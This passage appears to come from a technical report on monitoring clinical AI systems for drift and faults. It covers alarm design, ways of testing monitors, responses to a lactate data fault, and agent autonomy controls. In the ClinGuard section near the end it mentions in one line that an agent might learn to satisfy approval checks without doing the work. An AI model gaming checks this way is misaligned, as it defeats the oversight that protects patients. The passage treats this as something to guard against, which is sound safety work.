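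A control chart can miss slow drift if its reference period moves forward with the data. Suppose the share of missing lactate results rises by 0.1 percentage points a day, and the chart compares each day with the average of the previous 30. The gap stays at about 1.5 points, well within the chart's limits of plus or minus 12, even as the share rises from 20% to 56% over a year. With a fixed reference period, the gap would reach the limit after four months.

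The same problem affects methods that average all past data. If a signal is stable for 100 days, then jumps and stays at its new level for another 100, the average rises by half the jump. Franck and colleagues note that many versions of the Page–Hinkley detector even include the current observation in the baseline. Farran's method compares new cases with all earlier ones, so its signal also fades if the method doesn't detect the change in time.

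A fixed reference eventually goes out of date as the hospital changes. For run counts, the Mayo Clinic's radiology team calculates limits from earlier calendar years, allowing for growth in the number of scans. For scanner settings and patient characteristics, it uses the data with which it developed the algorithm. According to Cook and colleagues, the team may update the scanner and patient references once an algorithm has performed adequately under the new conditions. Requiring this evidence is a good rule, because automatic updates can make a fault part of the reference.

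### What an alarm message should contain

An alarm that reads "drift detected, p < 0.001" leaves the recipient to work out what happened and whether it matters. The message below continues the example of the missing lactate results.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| What changed | Lactate missing for 25% of patients, normally 20% |
| Since when | Probably day 5; alarm on day 11 |
| Where | Mostly two medical wards, at night |
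| Affected system | Sepsis model 2.1, about 100 patients a day |
| Possible harm | Risk may be too low for patients without a result; effect on missed cases unknown |
| Strength of evidence | CUSUM 5.5, limit 5; about one false alarm a year expected from this signal |
| Recent changes | New laboratory software on day 4 |
| Evidence | Link to the chart and to 20 affected records |
| Owner and deadline | Data engineer on duty, by the end of tomorrow |

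The alarm message should separate what the monitor measured from what that might mean. In this case, the monitor measured missing data, not missed sepsis. The message should also name one person to respond, because in a group of 12, each person can easily leave it to the others.

The data behind an alarm must be kept until someone has examined them. Luis and colleagues lost the monitoring data from one of their two trusts because the platform deleted raw data after 30 days and the team tried to extract them too late. The monitoring system should therefore automatically save a copy of the relevant records when it raises an alarm.

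### Severity and routing

An alarm's severity should depend on the possible harm and the number of patients exposed, not on the strength of the statistical evidence. In mid-2023, Clalit Health Services' monitor detected a change in lactate dehydrogenase, a laboratory value. In a simulation described by Noori and colleagues, leaving the change uncorrected would, after 18 months, have shifted the predicted risk of hospital admission by more than 0.1 percentage points for nearly 10% of patients, and by more than one point for about 1%. Such a fault needs repair, but not urgently. The same change in an input with a large effect on the model's predictions could have been urgent.

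There seems to be no agreed standard for response times, so the ones below are only a starting point.

| Severity | Example | Who receives it | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Sepsis scores stop, or an agent's orders conflict with allergies | On-call engineer and senior clinician, by pager | 15 minutes |
| High | Sepsis alerts per 100 patients double overnight | The system's clinical and technical owners, by phone | 2 hours |
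| Moderate | Missing lactate results rise from 20% to 25% | Data engineer, by ticket | Next working day |
| Low | Patients' average age rises by half a year | Monitoring team, on the dashboard | Weekly review |

If nobody acknowledges a critical alarm in time, the software should contact a second person. Several moderate alarms about the same system can also justify a higher alarm level, unless they all come from a single broken feed.

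The Mayo Clinic's ticket system automatically sorts users' error reports by severity, and users hear when a problem they reported has been solved. This feedback takes little effort and gives staff a reason to keep reporting.

It is less clear when to alert the clinicians who use the AI system. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, the study of the US Veterans Health Administration's risk score, recommends real-time alerts to users about some performance problems. Clinicians who know a score is unreliable can compensate, but clinicians already receive too many alerts. A sensible rule is to alert them only when they should do something differently, such as ignore the sepsis score on two wards until further notice.

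The hospital should write all of this down before the first alarm. *AI-enabled cardiovascular devices*, a 2026 guide, recommends a surveillance plan that specifies the measures, the important patient groups, the minimum sample sizes and what happens when a measure crosses its threshold. It suggests routine monthly reviews and closer monitoring after significant updates. Agreeing on thresholds in advance makes it harder for a team to raise one just because an alarm has become inconvenient.

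## Testing the monitor

Even with carefully chosen alarm limits, a hospital may not know whether its monitor would detect a broken laboratory feed. To find out, testers have to run the monitor on faults whose start time they know. They can use past incidents, artificial faults, live cases and drills, each of which tests something different.

### What to measure

A test should produce four numbers:

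- Probability of detection: the share of tests of a named fault in which the monitor raises the right alarm before a set deadline.
- Detection delay: the time from the start of the fault to the alarm.
- False alarms per month: alarms in periods without a fault.
- Patients exposed: the number of patients whose care the fault could affect before the alarm.

A monitor's detection rate, such as 90%, is meaningful only for a specified type of fault. Guan and colleagues distinguish gradual drift from sudden anomalies, such as one extreme laboratory value, and a monitor that detects drift well may miss an anomaly. If the monitor includes an AI judge, the judge's assessments also need to be compared separately with those of clinicians.

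When testing a monitor, it matters which signal raises the alarm. Suppose a monitor raises one false alarm a month and has seven days to detect a fault. There is a 21% chance of a false alarm in those seven days, so a monitor that could not detect the fault would still appear to catch it in about a fifth of tests. If the false alarms are spread evenly over 40 signals and only an alarm from the expected signal counts, the chance drops to 0.6%.

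A monitor can look fast if its average delay leaves out the faults it misses. Suppose monitor A detects nine of ten faults after two days and the tenth after 20, an average of 3.8 days. Monitor B detects the same nine after two days and misses the tenth, so its average is two days. If an audit finds the missed fault after 90 days, faults last 10.8 days on average under monitor B. At 100 patients a day, an average fault then affects 1,080 patients under monitor B and 380 under monitor A. The average delays in *KAISEN* leave out missed shifts, which makes detection under the strictest alarm limits look faster than it is.

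Monitors can be compared fairly only at the same false-alarm rate. *What Changed?* (2026) tried to adjust several common drift detectors so that they raised no false alarms on stable artificial data. DDM and EDDM raised false alarms at every setting tried. Page–Hinkley stopped raising them only at a threshold so high that it missed every change in one of the test datasets.

A combined score such as F1 can hide the trade-off between detecting drift and avoiding false alarms. *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction*, which simulated the network of breast-imaging centres described earlier, found that separate monitors with local reference data had a better F1 score than one central monitor. The separate monitors detected drift in 86% of the batches that contained it, compared with 55% for the central monitor, but they also raised false alarms in 14% of clean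 batches, compared with 7%. If each monitor tested one batch a week, the four separate monitors would together produce about 2.4 false alarms a month and the central one about 0.3.

### Replaying past incidents

In a replay, testers run the monitor through old records in time order. On each simulated day, it receives only the data that the hospital had on that day, so outcomes must arrive as late as they really did. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, a detector checked for a drop of more than 5% in positive predictive value. Its alarms lagged behind the drift by several days when labels were a week late. With labels a month late, it raised no alarm during the simulation, which lasted about 33 days.

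The most informative recent replay is the Toronto study by Subasri and colleagues. Their monitor detected three of four kinds of change with known dates, missing only the switch to a new troponin test. That result is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from 19% to 99%.

It isn't clear that the monitor should have reacted to the new troponin test. If the test didn't make the predictions worse, no alarm was needed. The researchers also chose the periods for their day-by-day analysis because they contained known changes, so the replay provides little evidence about false alarms in years without such changes.

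Few other studies from 2025 or 2026 test a monitor on real incidents. Noori and colleagues describe the change in lactate dehydrogenase that Clalit's monitor detected, and the Mayo Clinic's radiology team lists the faults it found. Neither account can include faults that nobody found. Kopanitsa tracked real deterioration in four systems but did not test an alarm on them.

Any hospital's own list of incidents has the same gap, because it contains only the faults that somebody noticed, which are probably the easier ones to detect. Replaying the incidents is still worth doing, because it is the only test that uses real faults with all their complications. Testers should set the alarm limits on other data first, or they will tune the monitor to the few incidents they have.

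### Injecting artificial faults

Testers can get more than a handful of incidents by adding faults to a copy of old records. They pick a start time at random, change the data from then on and run the monitor. They also run it on the unchanged data for the same period to see which alarms the fault caused. They know exactly when the fault started, and they can repeat the test with smaller and smaller faults until the monitor misses them.

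The monitor should run for weeks in each test. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) points out that researchers usually test detectors once on an artificial shift, whereas a deployed monitor tests its data repeatedly. The study used census data to simulate 30-day periods with and without gradual drift. The population stability index raised frequent false alarms when batches had fewer than about 200 records. Correcting for repeated tests greatly reduced false alarms, but often made the detectors less sensitive.

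Testers should also inject changes that do no harm. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) did this with two chest X-ray models in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*. Each model reduces an image to 1,024 features and calculates its findings from them. The researchers changed the features without changing any of the model's 18 outputs, at three strengths in each model. A monitor of the features raised an alarm in all six tests, while a monitor of the outputs raised none.

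Both monitors accurately measured what they tracked, but only the output monitor raised no alarm, which matched the lack of harm. The researchers then altered real images in 30 ways, such as blurring, rotating or darkening them. The feature monitor raised an alarm in 97% of the tests and the output monitor in 52%.

The best predictor of harm depended on how harm was defined. The change in average predicted probability was the best guide to the Brier score, which measures the error in predicted probabilities. For a loss of AUROC, the same signal did worse than guessing the average loss. A hospital therefore has to decide which kind of harm matters before it can say that a monitor detects harmful drift. The two models were weak on these images, with average AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.71, below the minimum of 0.75 that the researchers had set in advance. The researchers kept the models and disclosed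 the shortfall. Two better models gave the same result in the test with unchanged outputs.

Artificial faults are often cleaner than real ones. A tester might rename a laboratory code everywhere at midnight, but in a real hospital one new analyser may start using the new code while the others keep the old one. The troponin code that Mayo's model didn't recognise looked like a gradual fall in testing. So a detection rate measured on clean faults is probably too high. Testers can't inject faults that nobody has thought of, but they can make the test more realistic by injecting partial faults, such as one that affects a single ward or half of the results, and by starting some of them on holidays or during another change.

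### Silent runs on live cases

In a silent run, the monitor works on live data, but only the testing team sees its alarms. The team has to investigate every alarm to learn which ones are false. It should also record how long each investigation takes, since that determines how many alarms the hospital has time to investigate.

Testing on live data exposes problems that replaying old records misses. *P-WIN deployment* describes a 90-day silent run of a model that predicts critical deterioration in a children's intensive care unit, during which requests for data from the health record failed intermittently. A replay would not have revealed these failures, because it reads a finished database. The run tested a model, not a monitor, but a monitor depends on the same connections.

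*Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* recommends silent runs to estimate how often a model will raise alerts. In the children's unit, only about one alert in 25 was correct. A hospital can also run its monitor silently to count alarms.

Fosset and colleagues describe an example in which a sepsis model is tested silently for seven days after recalibration. A week is long enough to find a broken connection but too short to check accuracy. A hospital that scores 100 patients a day, 7% of whom have sepsis, would see only 49 cases that week. Sepsis labels also took 3 to 14 days to arrive in Kopanitsa's study.

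Even a longer run provides little evidence about detection, because a real fault may not occur during it. If serious faults occur once a year on average, a 90-day run has a 22% chance of containing one. The run mainly measures the false-alarm rate, and even that imprecisely. A monitor that raised no false alarms in three months could still have a true false-alarm rate of up to about one a month.

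### FAMOS: two hospital trusts and no known faults

The Federated AI Monitoring Service (FAMOS), from the study by Luis and colleagues, monitors AI at several hospitals at once. "Federated" means each hospital processes its own patients' data and shares only summary results with a central dashboard. In the simulation described earlier, FAMOS processed 898 old chest X-rays at one trust and 564 at the other. Results appeared on the dashboard after an average of 20 seconds.

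| What FAMOS monitored | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Images, first trust only | Look for unusual combinations of image features | 78 of 898 flagged, mostly for poor positioning, implants or artefacts |
| AI outputs, first trust only | Risk-adjusted CUSUM for each finding | One product had three signals and the other had one |
| Readers, both trusts | Eight readers accepted or rejected results in ten sessions over three months | Agreement stayed near 72% at the first trust and rose at the second |

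The study is good evidence that one monitor can run inside two hospitals' systems and handle products from different vendors. It doesn't show that the monitor detects faults, and it can't show what the monitor missed, because the team planted no faults and knew of none.

The team also selected the X-rays to include enough people of each sex and age group, enough inpatients and outpatients, and enough images with artefacts, instead of using an ordinary sequence of patients. False-alarm rates measured on such a selection may not apply to a normal week.

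The abstract presents the rising agreement at the second trust as a sign of automation bias, but the main text gives a more cautious interpretation, since nobody checked whether the accepted results were correct and readers may have learned when to trust the products. Readers at the first trust were experienced radiographers with time set aside for the task, while those at the second were radiology trainees who fitted it around clinical and on-call work. Some of the authors are from Newton's Tree, the company whose platform includes FAMOS, so an independent test would be valuable.

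Such a test needn't be expensive. Testers could run the same X-rays again and, halfway through, start sending side views or removing every tenth positive result for one finding. This would measure how often FAMOS detects such changes and how long it takes.

### Drills after launch

A drill introduces a planned fault into a monitor already in use, testing the staff as well as the software. *AI in Long-Term Care* notes that a valid alert protects nobody if no one is responsible for responding to it. A drill can reveal, for example, that alerts are going to a former employee's pager, which a replay can't.

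In a drill, an engineer adds a fault to the monitor's copy of the data at a time the on-call staff don't know, such as three o'clock on a Sunday morning. A coordinator records when someone acknowledges the alarm and when that person identifies the cause. Clinicians still see the real scores, so a drill is safer than showing them deliberate errors.

During a drill, the person on call might switch off a working sepsis alert, so the coordinator has to be ready to step in. Staff might also dismiss a real alarm as a drill, so they should treat every alarm as real until the coordinator tells them otherwise.

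Drills are too few to measure a detection rate. Four successes in four drills are compatible with a true rate as low as 40%. There seems to be no study of drills for clinical AI monitors. The closest example is *Implementation of an in situ simulation-based training*, a protocol for a randomised trial of simulations on hospital wards based on past adverse events. The researchers plan to compare adverse events over two years on wards that run the simulations and wards that hold only the usual case conferences. The protocol reports no results.

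The other tests also need repeating. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) recommends recalibrating alarm thresholds regularly and after major system changes, and a monitor with new thresholds needs a new test. For example, when the hospital in Bern changed its data system in 2024, the team there rebuilt its intensive care model's links to the data and ran the model silently before clinicians used it again.

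### A test plan for the sepsis score

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* also recommends setting detection-time targets according to risk. The plan below does this for a hospital that scores 100 patients a day, about 7% of whom have sepsis. Testers start each fault at 20 random times in two years of old records. The deadlines are suggestions, not an established standard.

| Fault | How to create it | Expected signal | Maximum delay | Patients exposed by then |
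|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renamed laboratory field | Give lactate a code that the model can't read | Unknown-code error; missing lactate rises from 20% to 100% | 4 hours | 17 |
| Six-hour data delay | Hold back all vital signs for six hours | Newest vital sign in the hospital is hours old, not minutes | 2 hours | 8 |
| New patient group | Add cancer patients until their share rises from 5% to 8% | Share of cancer patients, then calibration in that group | 14 days | 112 cancer patients |
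| Changed outcome definition | Relabel old cases so that 10% of patients count as having sepsis | More recorded sepsis, with inputs and scores unchanged | 30 days | None directly |

**Renamed field.** A complete renaming could be detected in under two and a half hours. Ten patients arrive in that time, and ten in a row without a lactate result would occur by chance only about once in ten million times. A partial renaming is much harder to detect. If only one ward with a tenth of the patients uses the new code, the missing share rises from 20% to 28%, and a CUSUM would need four or five days to react. Only an error message for unknown codes would meet the deadline. *From Raw Hospital Records to an AI-Ready Surveillance Dataset* recommends such errors for hospital data. It also recommends checking that the software outputs as many records as it receives, which caught two bugs during development.

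When a six-hour data delay begins, no new vital signs arrive for six hours. After that, they arrive steadily again, but each is six hours late. A count of missing values may not reveal the delay, so the monitor has to track the age of each measurement.

**New patients.** An extra three cancer patients a day should trigger a CUSUM alarm in about a week. The alarm shows only that the patients have changed. Checking their scores requires labels, which take weeks to collect at eight cancer patients a day.

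**Outcome definition.** Here the model and the patients stay the same, and only the records of who had sepsis change. Most of the 30 days allows time for labels to arrive and the extra cases to add up. Pure concept drift looks identical because it also produces more sepsis with the same inputs and scores. The testers should therefore check whether the team can find the cause, for example by applying the old definition to a sample of recent patients. A team that retrains the model without finding the cause fails the test, even if the alarm came on time.

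### How sure the results are

If the monitor catches 18 of the 20 renamed fields before the deadline, its observed detection rate is 90%, but the result is compatible with a true rate from about 68% to 99%.

| Faults caught | 95% confidence interval for the true rate |
|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 68–99% |
| 20 of 20 | 83–100% |
| 45 of 50 | 78–97% |
| 90 of 100 | 82–95% |

To be 95% confident that a monitor catches more than 90% of a certain kind of fault, testers need 29 tests of that kind without a miss. Pooling results from different kinds of fault doesn't remove this requirement. For example, if a monitor catches 18 of 20 faults, including all 15 renamed fields but only three of five data delays, its detection rate for delays could be anywhere from 15% to 95%.

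These intervals assume independent tests, but faults inserted into the same two years of records are only partly independent. The intervals also cover only the artificial fault, not the messier real one. *KAISEN* shows how much chance can affect the results. It repeated its tests on 16 diseases with three random seeds, the numbers that determine a computer's random choices. With the middle alarm limit, the monitor detected 9 of 16 shifts with one seed, 15 with another and all 16 with the third, which also produced all 27 false alarms. A team that had used only one seed could have reported a detection rate as low as 56% or as high as 100%.

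False-alarm rates are just as uncertain. Badea and colleagues tested their monitors on 30 sets of unaltered images at a time, and two false alarms in 30 gave a confidence interval of 0.8% to 22%. At one test a day, that range runs from one false alarm every four months to almost seven a month. A year of old records gives a better estimate, since six false alarms in 12 months are compatible with a rate of 0.2 to 1.1 a month.

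### Whether monitoring helps patients

A monitor could pass all of these tests and still not help patients. No published trial seems to show that monitoring a clinical AI system improves patient outcomes. *From bedside to bench* reports that studies of patient impact are scarce even for the predictive tools themselves, including those in routine use. Fosset and colleagues explain that monitoring data can't supply this evidence, because if deaths fall after a hospital installs a monitor, nobody knows how many patients would have died without it.

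The closest evidence comes from control charts for surgery, and it is mixed. Duclos, Chollet and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of monitoring surgical outcomes using control charts*, randomly assigned 40 French surgical departments to receive quarterly charts of their patients' outcomes or to continue as usual. The trial included 155,362 patients. In the departments that received charts, the risk of death, intensive care, reoperation or a severe complication fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the control group (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 1.4), or about one event prevented for every 114 patients.

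*Early Recognition and Response to Increases in Surgical Site Infections* (Baker, Ilieş and colleagues, 2021) found no such benefit at 29 American community hospitals. Control charts led to 104 formal investigations, and ordinary surveillance to 25. In 90% of the infections that investigators examined, staff had fallen short on at least two of ten recommended practices. Yet the infection rate was 0.87% with the charts and 0.79% without them, a difference that could be due to chance.

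The charts in the American trial found real problems, so poor detection doesn't explain the result, but the response to them may. The French departments each had two trained staff members who ran team meetings, kept a logbook and drew up improvement plans, and the departments recorded an average of 20 changes in care. Departments that followed the programme closely improved more, although they may simply have been better run. The French trial also can't separate the effect of the charts from that of the meetings. For AI, this suggests testing the monitor together with the people and procedures that respond to it.

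A trial could install the same AI system and monitor at many hospitals. Each monitor would run silently until a randomly chosen date, when the hospital would start receiving its alarms. This stepped-wedge design, which Baker and colleagues also used, leaves every hospital with a working monitor. Bern is testing its intensive care model by switching parts of the unit back and forth between trial periods. That would work poorly for a monitor, because a fault repaired in one period stays repaired in the next.

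Deaths are probably the wrong main outcome for a trial of monitoring. Suppose each hospital has one serious fault a year, which makes its sepsis model miss an extra 30% of cases. Suppose also that monitoring shortens the fault from 60 days to ten. At seven sepsis cases a day, that prevents 105 missed cases a year. If each missed case raises the risk of death by five percentage points, monitoring saves about five of each hospital's 2,555 sepsis patients a year. Detecting that fall in mortality, from 15% to 14.8%, would take about 470,000 sepsis patients in each group, or a year's cases from 185 such hospitals, before allowing for differences between hospitals.

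The number of patients exposed to a fault is a more practical main outcome, with missed sepsis and delayed antibiotics as further measures. Researchers could count exposure in both groups, because the silent monitors and a later audit of the records would reveal faults that the hospitals didn't notice. An independent safety board would have to see the withheld alarms and release any that pointed to serious danger. Releasing alarms would make the two groups more alike and the benefit harder to detect, but it would be unethical to knowingly leave patients exposed to a dangerous fault.

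## Responding to an alarm

A data engineer had until the end of the next day to respond to the alarm about missing lactate results. Lactate was missing for 25% of the sepsis model's patients, up from 20%, mostly at night on two medical wards. The rise began the day after the laboratory installed new software. The engineer had to find out whether the fault was real, what caused it and which patients it affected.

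### Confirming the fault and finding the cause

Many alarms are false. If a monitor raises one false alarm a month and detects four real faults a year, only a quarter of its alarms are real, so the first check should be quick. Opening a few records is faster than waiting for another week of data, though the extra data would also help to show whether the alarm is real.

Suppose the engineer compares the 20 records linked to the alarm with the patients' charts. In 12 cases, nobody had ordered a lactate test, which is normal. In the other eight, the laboratory had reported a result before the model ran, but the model never received it, so the alarm reflects a real fault rather than chance.

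Staff reports can also confirm a fault, if they reach the right person. Joyce, Economou and Silcox (2026) note in *AI Safety in Health Systems* that patients often notice harm first but rarely know that AI played a part in their care. Some health systems therefore send every safety report that might involve AI to a specialist. Such reports may be fairly common. In a survey of 124 American quality and safety leaders, nearly a third had come across an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading (AuntMinnie, *ECRI expands reporting network to track AI errors in patient care*).

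The new laboratory software is an obvious possible cause, but something changes in a hospital nearly every week, so the timing alone is weak evidence. The engineer finds that all eight results came from the analyser used at night, and that the new software gives that analyser's lactate results a code the model doesn't recognise. To test this explanation, the engineer adds the code to a copy of the system, and the model then reads all eight results.

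### Limiting harm before the repair

A hospital can often reduce the harm before it has repaired the fault, and sometimes before it knows the cause.

| Action | When it helps | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Warn users | They can compensate, for example by checking a result themselves | Busy staff miss or forget warnings |
| Change the alert threshold | All scores are wrong by a similar factor | The displayed risks stay wrong |
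| Return to the previous version | An update caused the fault | Useless if the patients or data have changed |
| Stop use for some patients | The fault affects one ward, scanner or patient group | Those patients lose the tool |
| Switch the tool off | Its outputs do more harm than having none | Staff must manage without it |

Changing the threshold works well for the software fault that halved every score in the table of ten invented patients. Lowering it from 40% to 20% brings back alerts for the same four patients. But nurses would still see a risk of 40% for a patient whose risk is 80%, and someone would have to restore the old threshold when the scores are repaired.

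The best response to the lactate fault is to tell nurses on the two wards to check lactate themselves at night, whatever the score. Lowering the threshold would be worse, because it would add alerts for everyone to help the 5% of patients whose results the model can't read. Returning to an earlier version of the model wouldn't help, because that version couldn't process the new code either.

Stopping a tool for one group of patients is useful when a fault will take longer to repair. Fosset and colleagues describe a trial design in which researchers withdraw a sepsis algorithm from a group of patients it may be harming, retrain it on new data from that group and then reintroduce it. The algorithm stays in use for everyone else in the meantime.

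Staff also need to know who may take these steps. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports a talk by Marcus Schabacker, the head of ECRI, a non-profit organisation that tests medical devices. He urged hospitals to decide who has this authority before they introduce a tool. The article distinguishes three decisions: overriding the tool immediately, suspending it across a unit, and declaring it safe to use again. A bedside nurse has to be able to override the tool at any hour, but declaring it safe again can wait for a meeting.

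### Removing a tool that staff rely on

A hospital deciding whether to switch off a faulty tool should compare how well staff do with it and how well they would do without it today. Suppose staff recognise 90% of sepsis cases in time with a working alert, 80% with the faulty one and 70% with none. At seven cases a day, switching the alert off for three days would delay treatment for about two more patients than leaving it on.

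The 70% is the hardest figure to know. The hospital may have measured it before installing the alert, but staff may have since lost skill or dropped the routines they used before. On the other hand, a tool that floods nurses with alerts can be worse than no tool, which is why Michigan's hospital turned off its sepsis alerts in 2020.

Removing a tool also adds work for staff. When the Mayo Clinic's software for outlining arteries kept crashing, specialists had to do the work by hand, and the median turnaround more than doubled.

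*Towards a framework for evaluating the safety, acceptability and efficacy of AI* (2021) recommends a plan for safely removing any AI system that starts to fail. A hospital would also need the plan if it lost technical support, for example because the vendor went out of business. For a sepsis alert, the plan could specify who tells each ward that the alert is off, and have nurses calculate a simple warning score by hand every four hours. Trying the plan on one ward for a day would show whether nurses have time for it.

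### Tracing the patients

The engineer repairs the lactate fault at the end of day 12. Over the eight days it lasted, the model scored 800 patients and failed to read lactate results for about 40 of them. To find out which patients this mattered for, the engineer reruns the model on the stored inputs, adding each lactate result as it stood at the time. Suppose six of the 40 patients now score above the 6% alert threshold.

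A senior doctor immediately sees the two patients still in hospital, then reviews the charts of the other four. The results were visible in the charts all along, and in five of the six cases a doctor had acted on them. The sixth patient had sepsis and received antibiotics three hours late. The hospital tells that patient what happened and files a safety report.

Without stored inputs, someone would have to review all 800 charts. At ten minutes each, that would take 133 hours instead of one.

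The search should start at the earliest date the fault could plausibly have begun, not on the day of the alarm. In this case the CUSUM estimate of the start is about day 5, but the laboratory installed its software on day 4, so the engineer checks day 4 too.

### Repair, restart and closure

The repair is one line in a list of laboratory codes. To confirm that it worked, the hospital tracks the share of missing results for a week. That share normally varies by 4 percentage points from day to day, so a seven-day average varies by about 1.5. If the fault were still there, the average would be 5 points too high, which would be easy to distinguish from normal variation.

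The hospital can then withdraw the warning to the two wards, but it shouldn't close the alarm until it has dealt with what made the fault possible. The laboratory agrees to announce code changes in advance, the engineer adds an error message for unknown codes, and the testers add this fault to the set they use to test the monitor.

Restarting a tool after a complete switch-off requires more evidence. The repaired tool should first run silently and then return on one ward. Joyce and colleagues recommend that the team overseeing a tool include as few of the people who run it as possible. This separation is most valuable at a restart, when the people who run the tool are under pressure to bring it back.

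### Stanford's monitoring plans

Stanford Health Care decides how to respond to an alarm before one occurs. Under its framework, described in *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care*, each monitoring plan states what to measure, when to review it, who must act when the system doesn't behave as intended, and what they should do.

The framework covers three areas. System integrity means the software is running without errors and changes in other hospital systems haven't disrupted it. Performance means its outputs stay accurate as care changes. Impact means it still benefits clinicians and patients. The table gives an example of such a plan for the sepsis model, with invented dates and limits.

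| Area | Metric | Review | Responsible | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Share of scheduled scores produced | Continuous | On-call data engineer | Below 99% for an hour: tell wards to score by hand, then repair |
| Performance | Sensitivity and calibration slope | 15 January 2027, then quarterly | Data scientist | Sensitivity clearly below 75% or slope below 0.8: recalibrate and test again within 30 days |
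| Impact | Time from alert to antibiotics | 1 March 2027, then every six months | Lead physician for sepsis | No faster than before the alert: change the workflow or retire the tool |

The impact review can lead the hospital to retire even an accurate model. If nurses already suspect sepsis whenever the alert goes off, the alert interrupts them with little benefit. The Stanford team acknowledges that people in a large organisation often define success differently. For example, the lead physician may want earlier sepsis warnings, while nurses may want fewer.

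### Reducing an agent's autonomy automatically

An agent can do a lot of damage while people work through these steps. ClinGuard, the Duke University design for agents that arrange referrals and discharges, therefore includes an automatic response. Wu and colleagues define three levels of autonomy, which they set separately for each type of task and each unit:

- Level 0: the agent drafts actions but carries out none.
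- Level 1: a person approves every action.
- Level 2: the agent acts alone, but only on defined, low-risk administrative tasks.

When something goes wrong, a circuit breaker lowers the level and sends the remaining work to people. A failed delivery or a cluster of blocked proposals should trigger it within seconds. For slower problems, such as drift or differences between patient groups, ClinGuard uses a CUSUM that compares current behaviour with a baseline from the silent run. The team measures a new baseline whenever the model or the rules change.

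A perfect record also triggers a review. If the gate approves every proposal and the rules haven't changed recently, the agent may have learned to satisfy the checks without doing the work properly.

In bench tests, the circuit breaker took less than half a millisecond to act, and a separate kill switch, which shuts down a whole workflow, took 0.13 milliseconds. These times are measured from the trigger, so they don't include how long ClinGuard would take to notice a real fault. ClinGuard hasn't run in live care. A planned trial at Duke would start each unit at level 0 and then move it to level 1, with the conditions for a downgrade written in advance.

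Lowering an agent's autonomy creates work for people. If an agent sends 300 routine messages a day and each approval takes two minutes, lowering it from level 2 to level 1 adds ten hours of review that day. Without spare staff, either the messages wait or reviewers approve them without reading them. For some tasks, going back to the old manual process may be safer.

### Accepting or rejecting an updated model

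If drift has made a model less accurate, retraining may fix it, but the retrained version could be worse than the old one. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026, *npj Digital Medicine*) describes a system from Sweden's Karolinska Institutet for deciding whether to use an update. The system checks separately whether the new version is good enough to release and whether the version already in use is still safe.

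To answer the first question, AEGIS tests each new version on the same set of patients, whose data must be kept out of training. It also computes a drift score from 0 to 1 by comparing the distributions of the model's inputs. The table shows the main rules used in a test with a sepsis model.

| Decision | Rule | Example from the test |
|---|---|---|
| Reject | Sensitivity below 65% | 42.8%, after training on corrupted records |
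| Clinical review | Sensitivity below 66%, specificity below 60%, or sensitivity more than 1.5 points below the first version's 72.3% | Sensitivity of 70.2% |
| Conditional approval, with closer monitoring | Drift score from 0.30 to 0.70 | 0.41, with data from a second hospital |
| Approve | All checks passed | Sensitivity of 75.3%, no drift |

The second output is an alarm about the version in use, which goes off if that version performs too poorly on new patients or if the drift score exceeds 0.90. The worst combination is an alarm and a rejected update, because the hospital then has no safe version and has to consider switching the tool off.

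The researchers designed the sepsis data to produce each of these decisions, so the test shows that the software follows its rules, not that the rules are good. One approval is questionable, because AEGIS approved a version with 69.7% sensitivity after sending the previous one, which had 70.2%, to clinicians for review. By then the data had drifted enough to set off the alarm about the old version, and AEGIS lets the new version through in that situation. Afdideh and colleagues argue that a risk in the field strengthens the case for releasing the update. But the approval was based on the fixed set of patients, which doesn't show that the new version would perform any better on the unusual ones. A hospital should have clinicians review such an update before releasing it.

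In a test on real differences between two hospitals, the drift score passed 0.30 for every batch of 500 patients from the second hospital, but for only 11% of batches of 200. There were no false alarms in 100 batches of each size, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. However, the score never reached 0.90, so drift alone would not have triggered the alarm even if all the patients had been replaced with another hospital's.

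The team also tested AEGIS on 12 updates of a model that outlines brain tumours, scoring each update from 0 to 1 by how well its outlines overlapped with experts'. AEGIS approved five updates, the best of which scored 0.742, and rejected the last five, whose scores fell to 0.698. Allowing each update to score 0.019 less than the last approved one would have meant accepting all of the last five, because each time a slightly worse update is approved, the standard for the next one drops. A hospital that allows small drops in performance should therefore also set a fixed minimum score.

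The rejected tumour models had improved on the newest scans while getting worse on the fixed set. If a hospital's patients have changed permanently, an old fixed set may lead it to reject the better model, so the hospital needs to replace the set occasionally and document each replacement. AEGIS doesn't detect concept drift directly, and the researchers describe all its thresholds as illustrative.

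Hospitals usually can't retrain a commercial product, and in the United States the manufacturer may need new clearance to update it. The manufacturer can avoid this with a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), in which the FDA agrees in advance to certain kinds of change. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that most manufacturers don't use one. A hospital may therefore have to rely on warnings or a changed threshold for months.

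### Who has to monitor

In the United States, few binding rules require continuous monitoring of clinical AI. *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that the FDA regulates only some clinical AI. Joyce and colleagues note that many documentation and administrative tools fall outside the FDA's authority, and sometimes outside any federal regulation.

If a product counts as a medical device, hospitals must report within ten working days any death or serious injury the device may have caused. Deaths must be reported to both the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer. Gradual drift isn't a reportable event. The American Hospital Association's *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* points out that the reporting form has categories only for malfunctions, injuries and deaths, and suggests adding categories that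 would help identify drift.

The FDA can also order a manufacturer to collect data on a product already on sale, under Section 522 of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. According to Paragon Health Institute's *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (2025), the FDA has said that this authority is limited and that the agency lacks the resources to use it much more widely.

In 2025 the FDA asked for comments on how to measure AI devices' performance in real use. The hospital association suggested requiring manufacturers to monitor their products, with stricter duties for riskier ones. RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* reports that manufacturers argued existing quality rules were enough because they already cover complaints and surveillance. Each side prefers an arrangement that gives it less new work.

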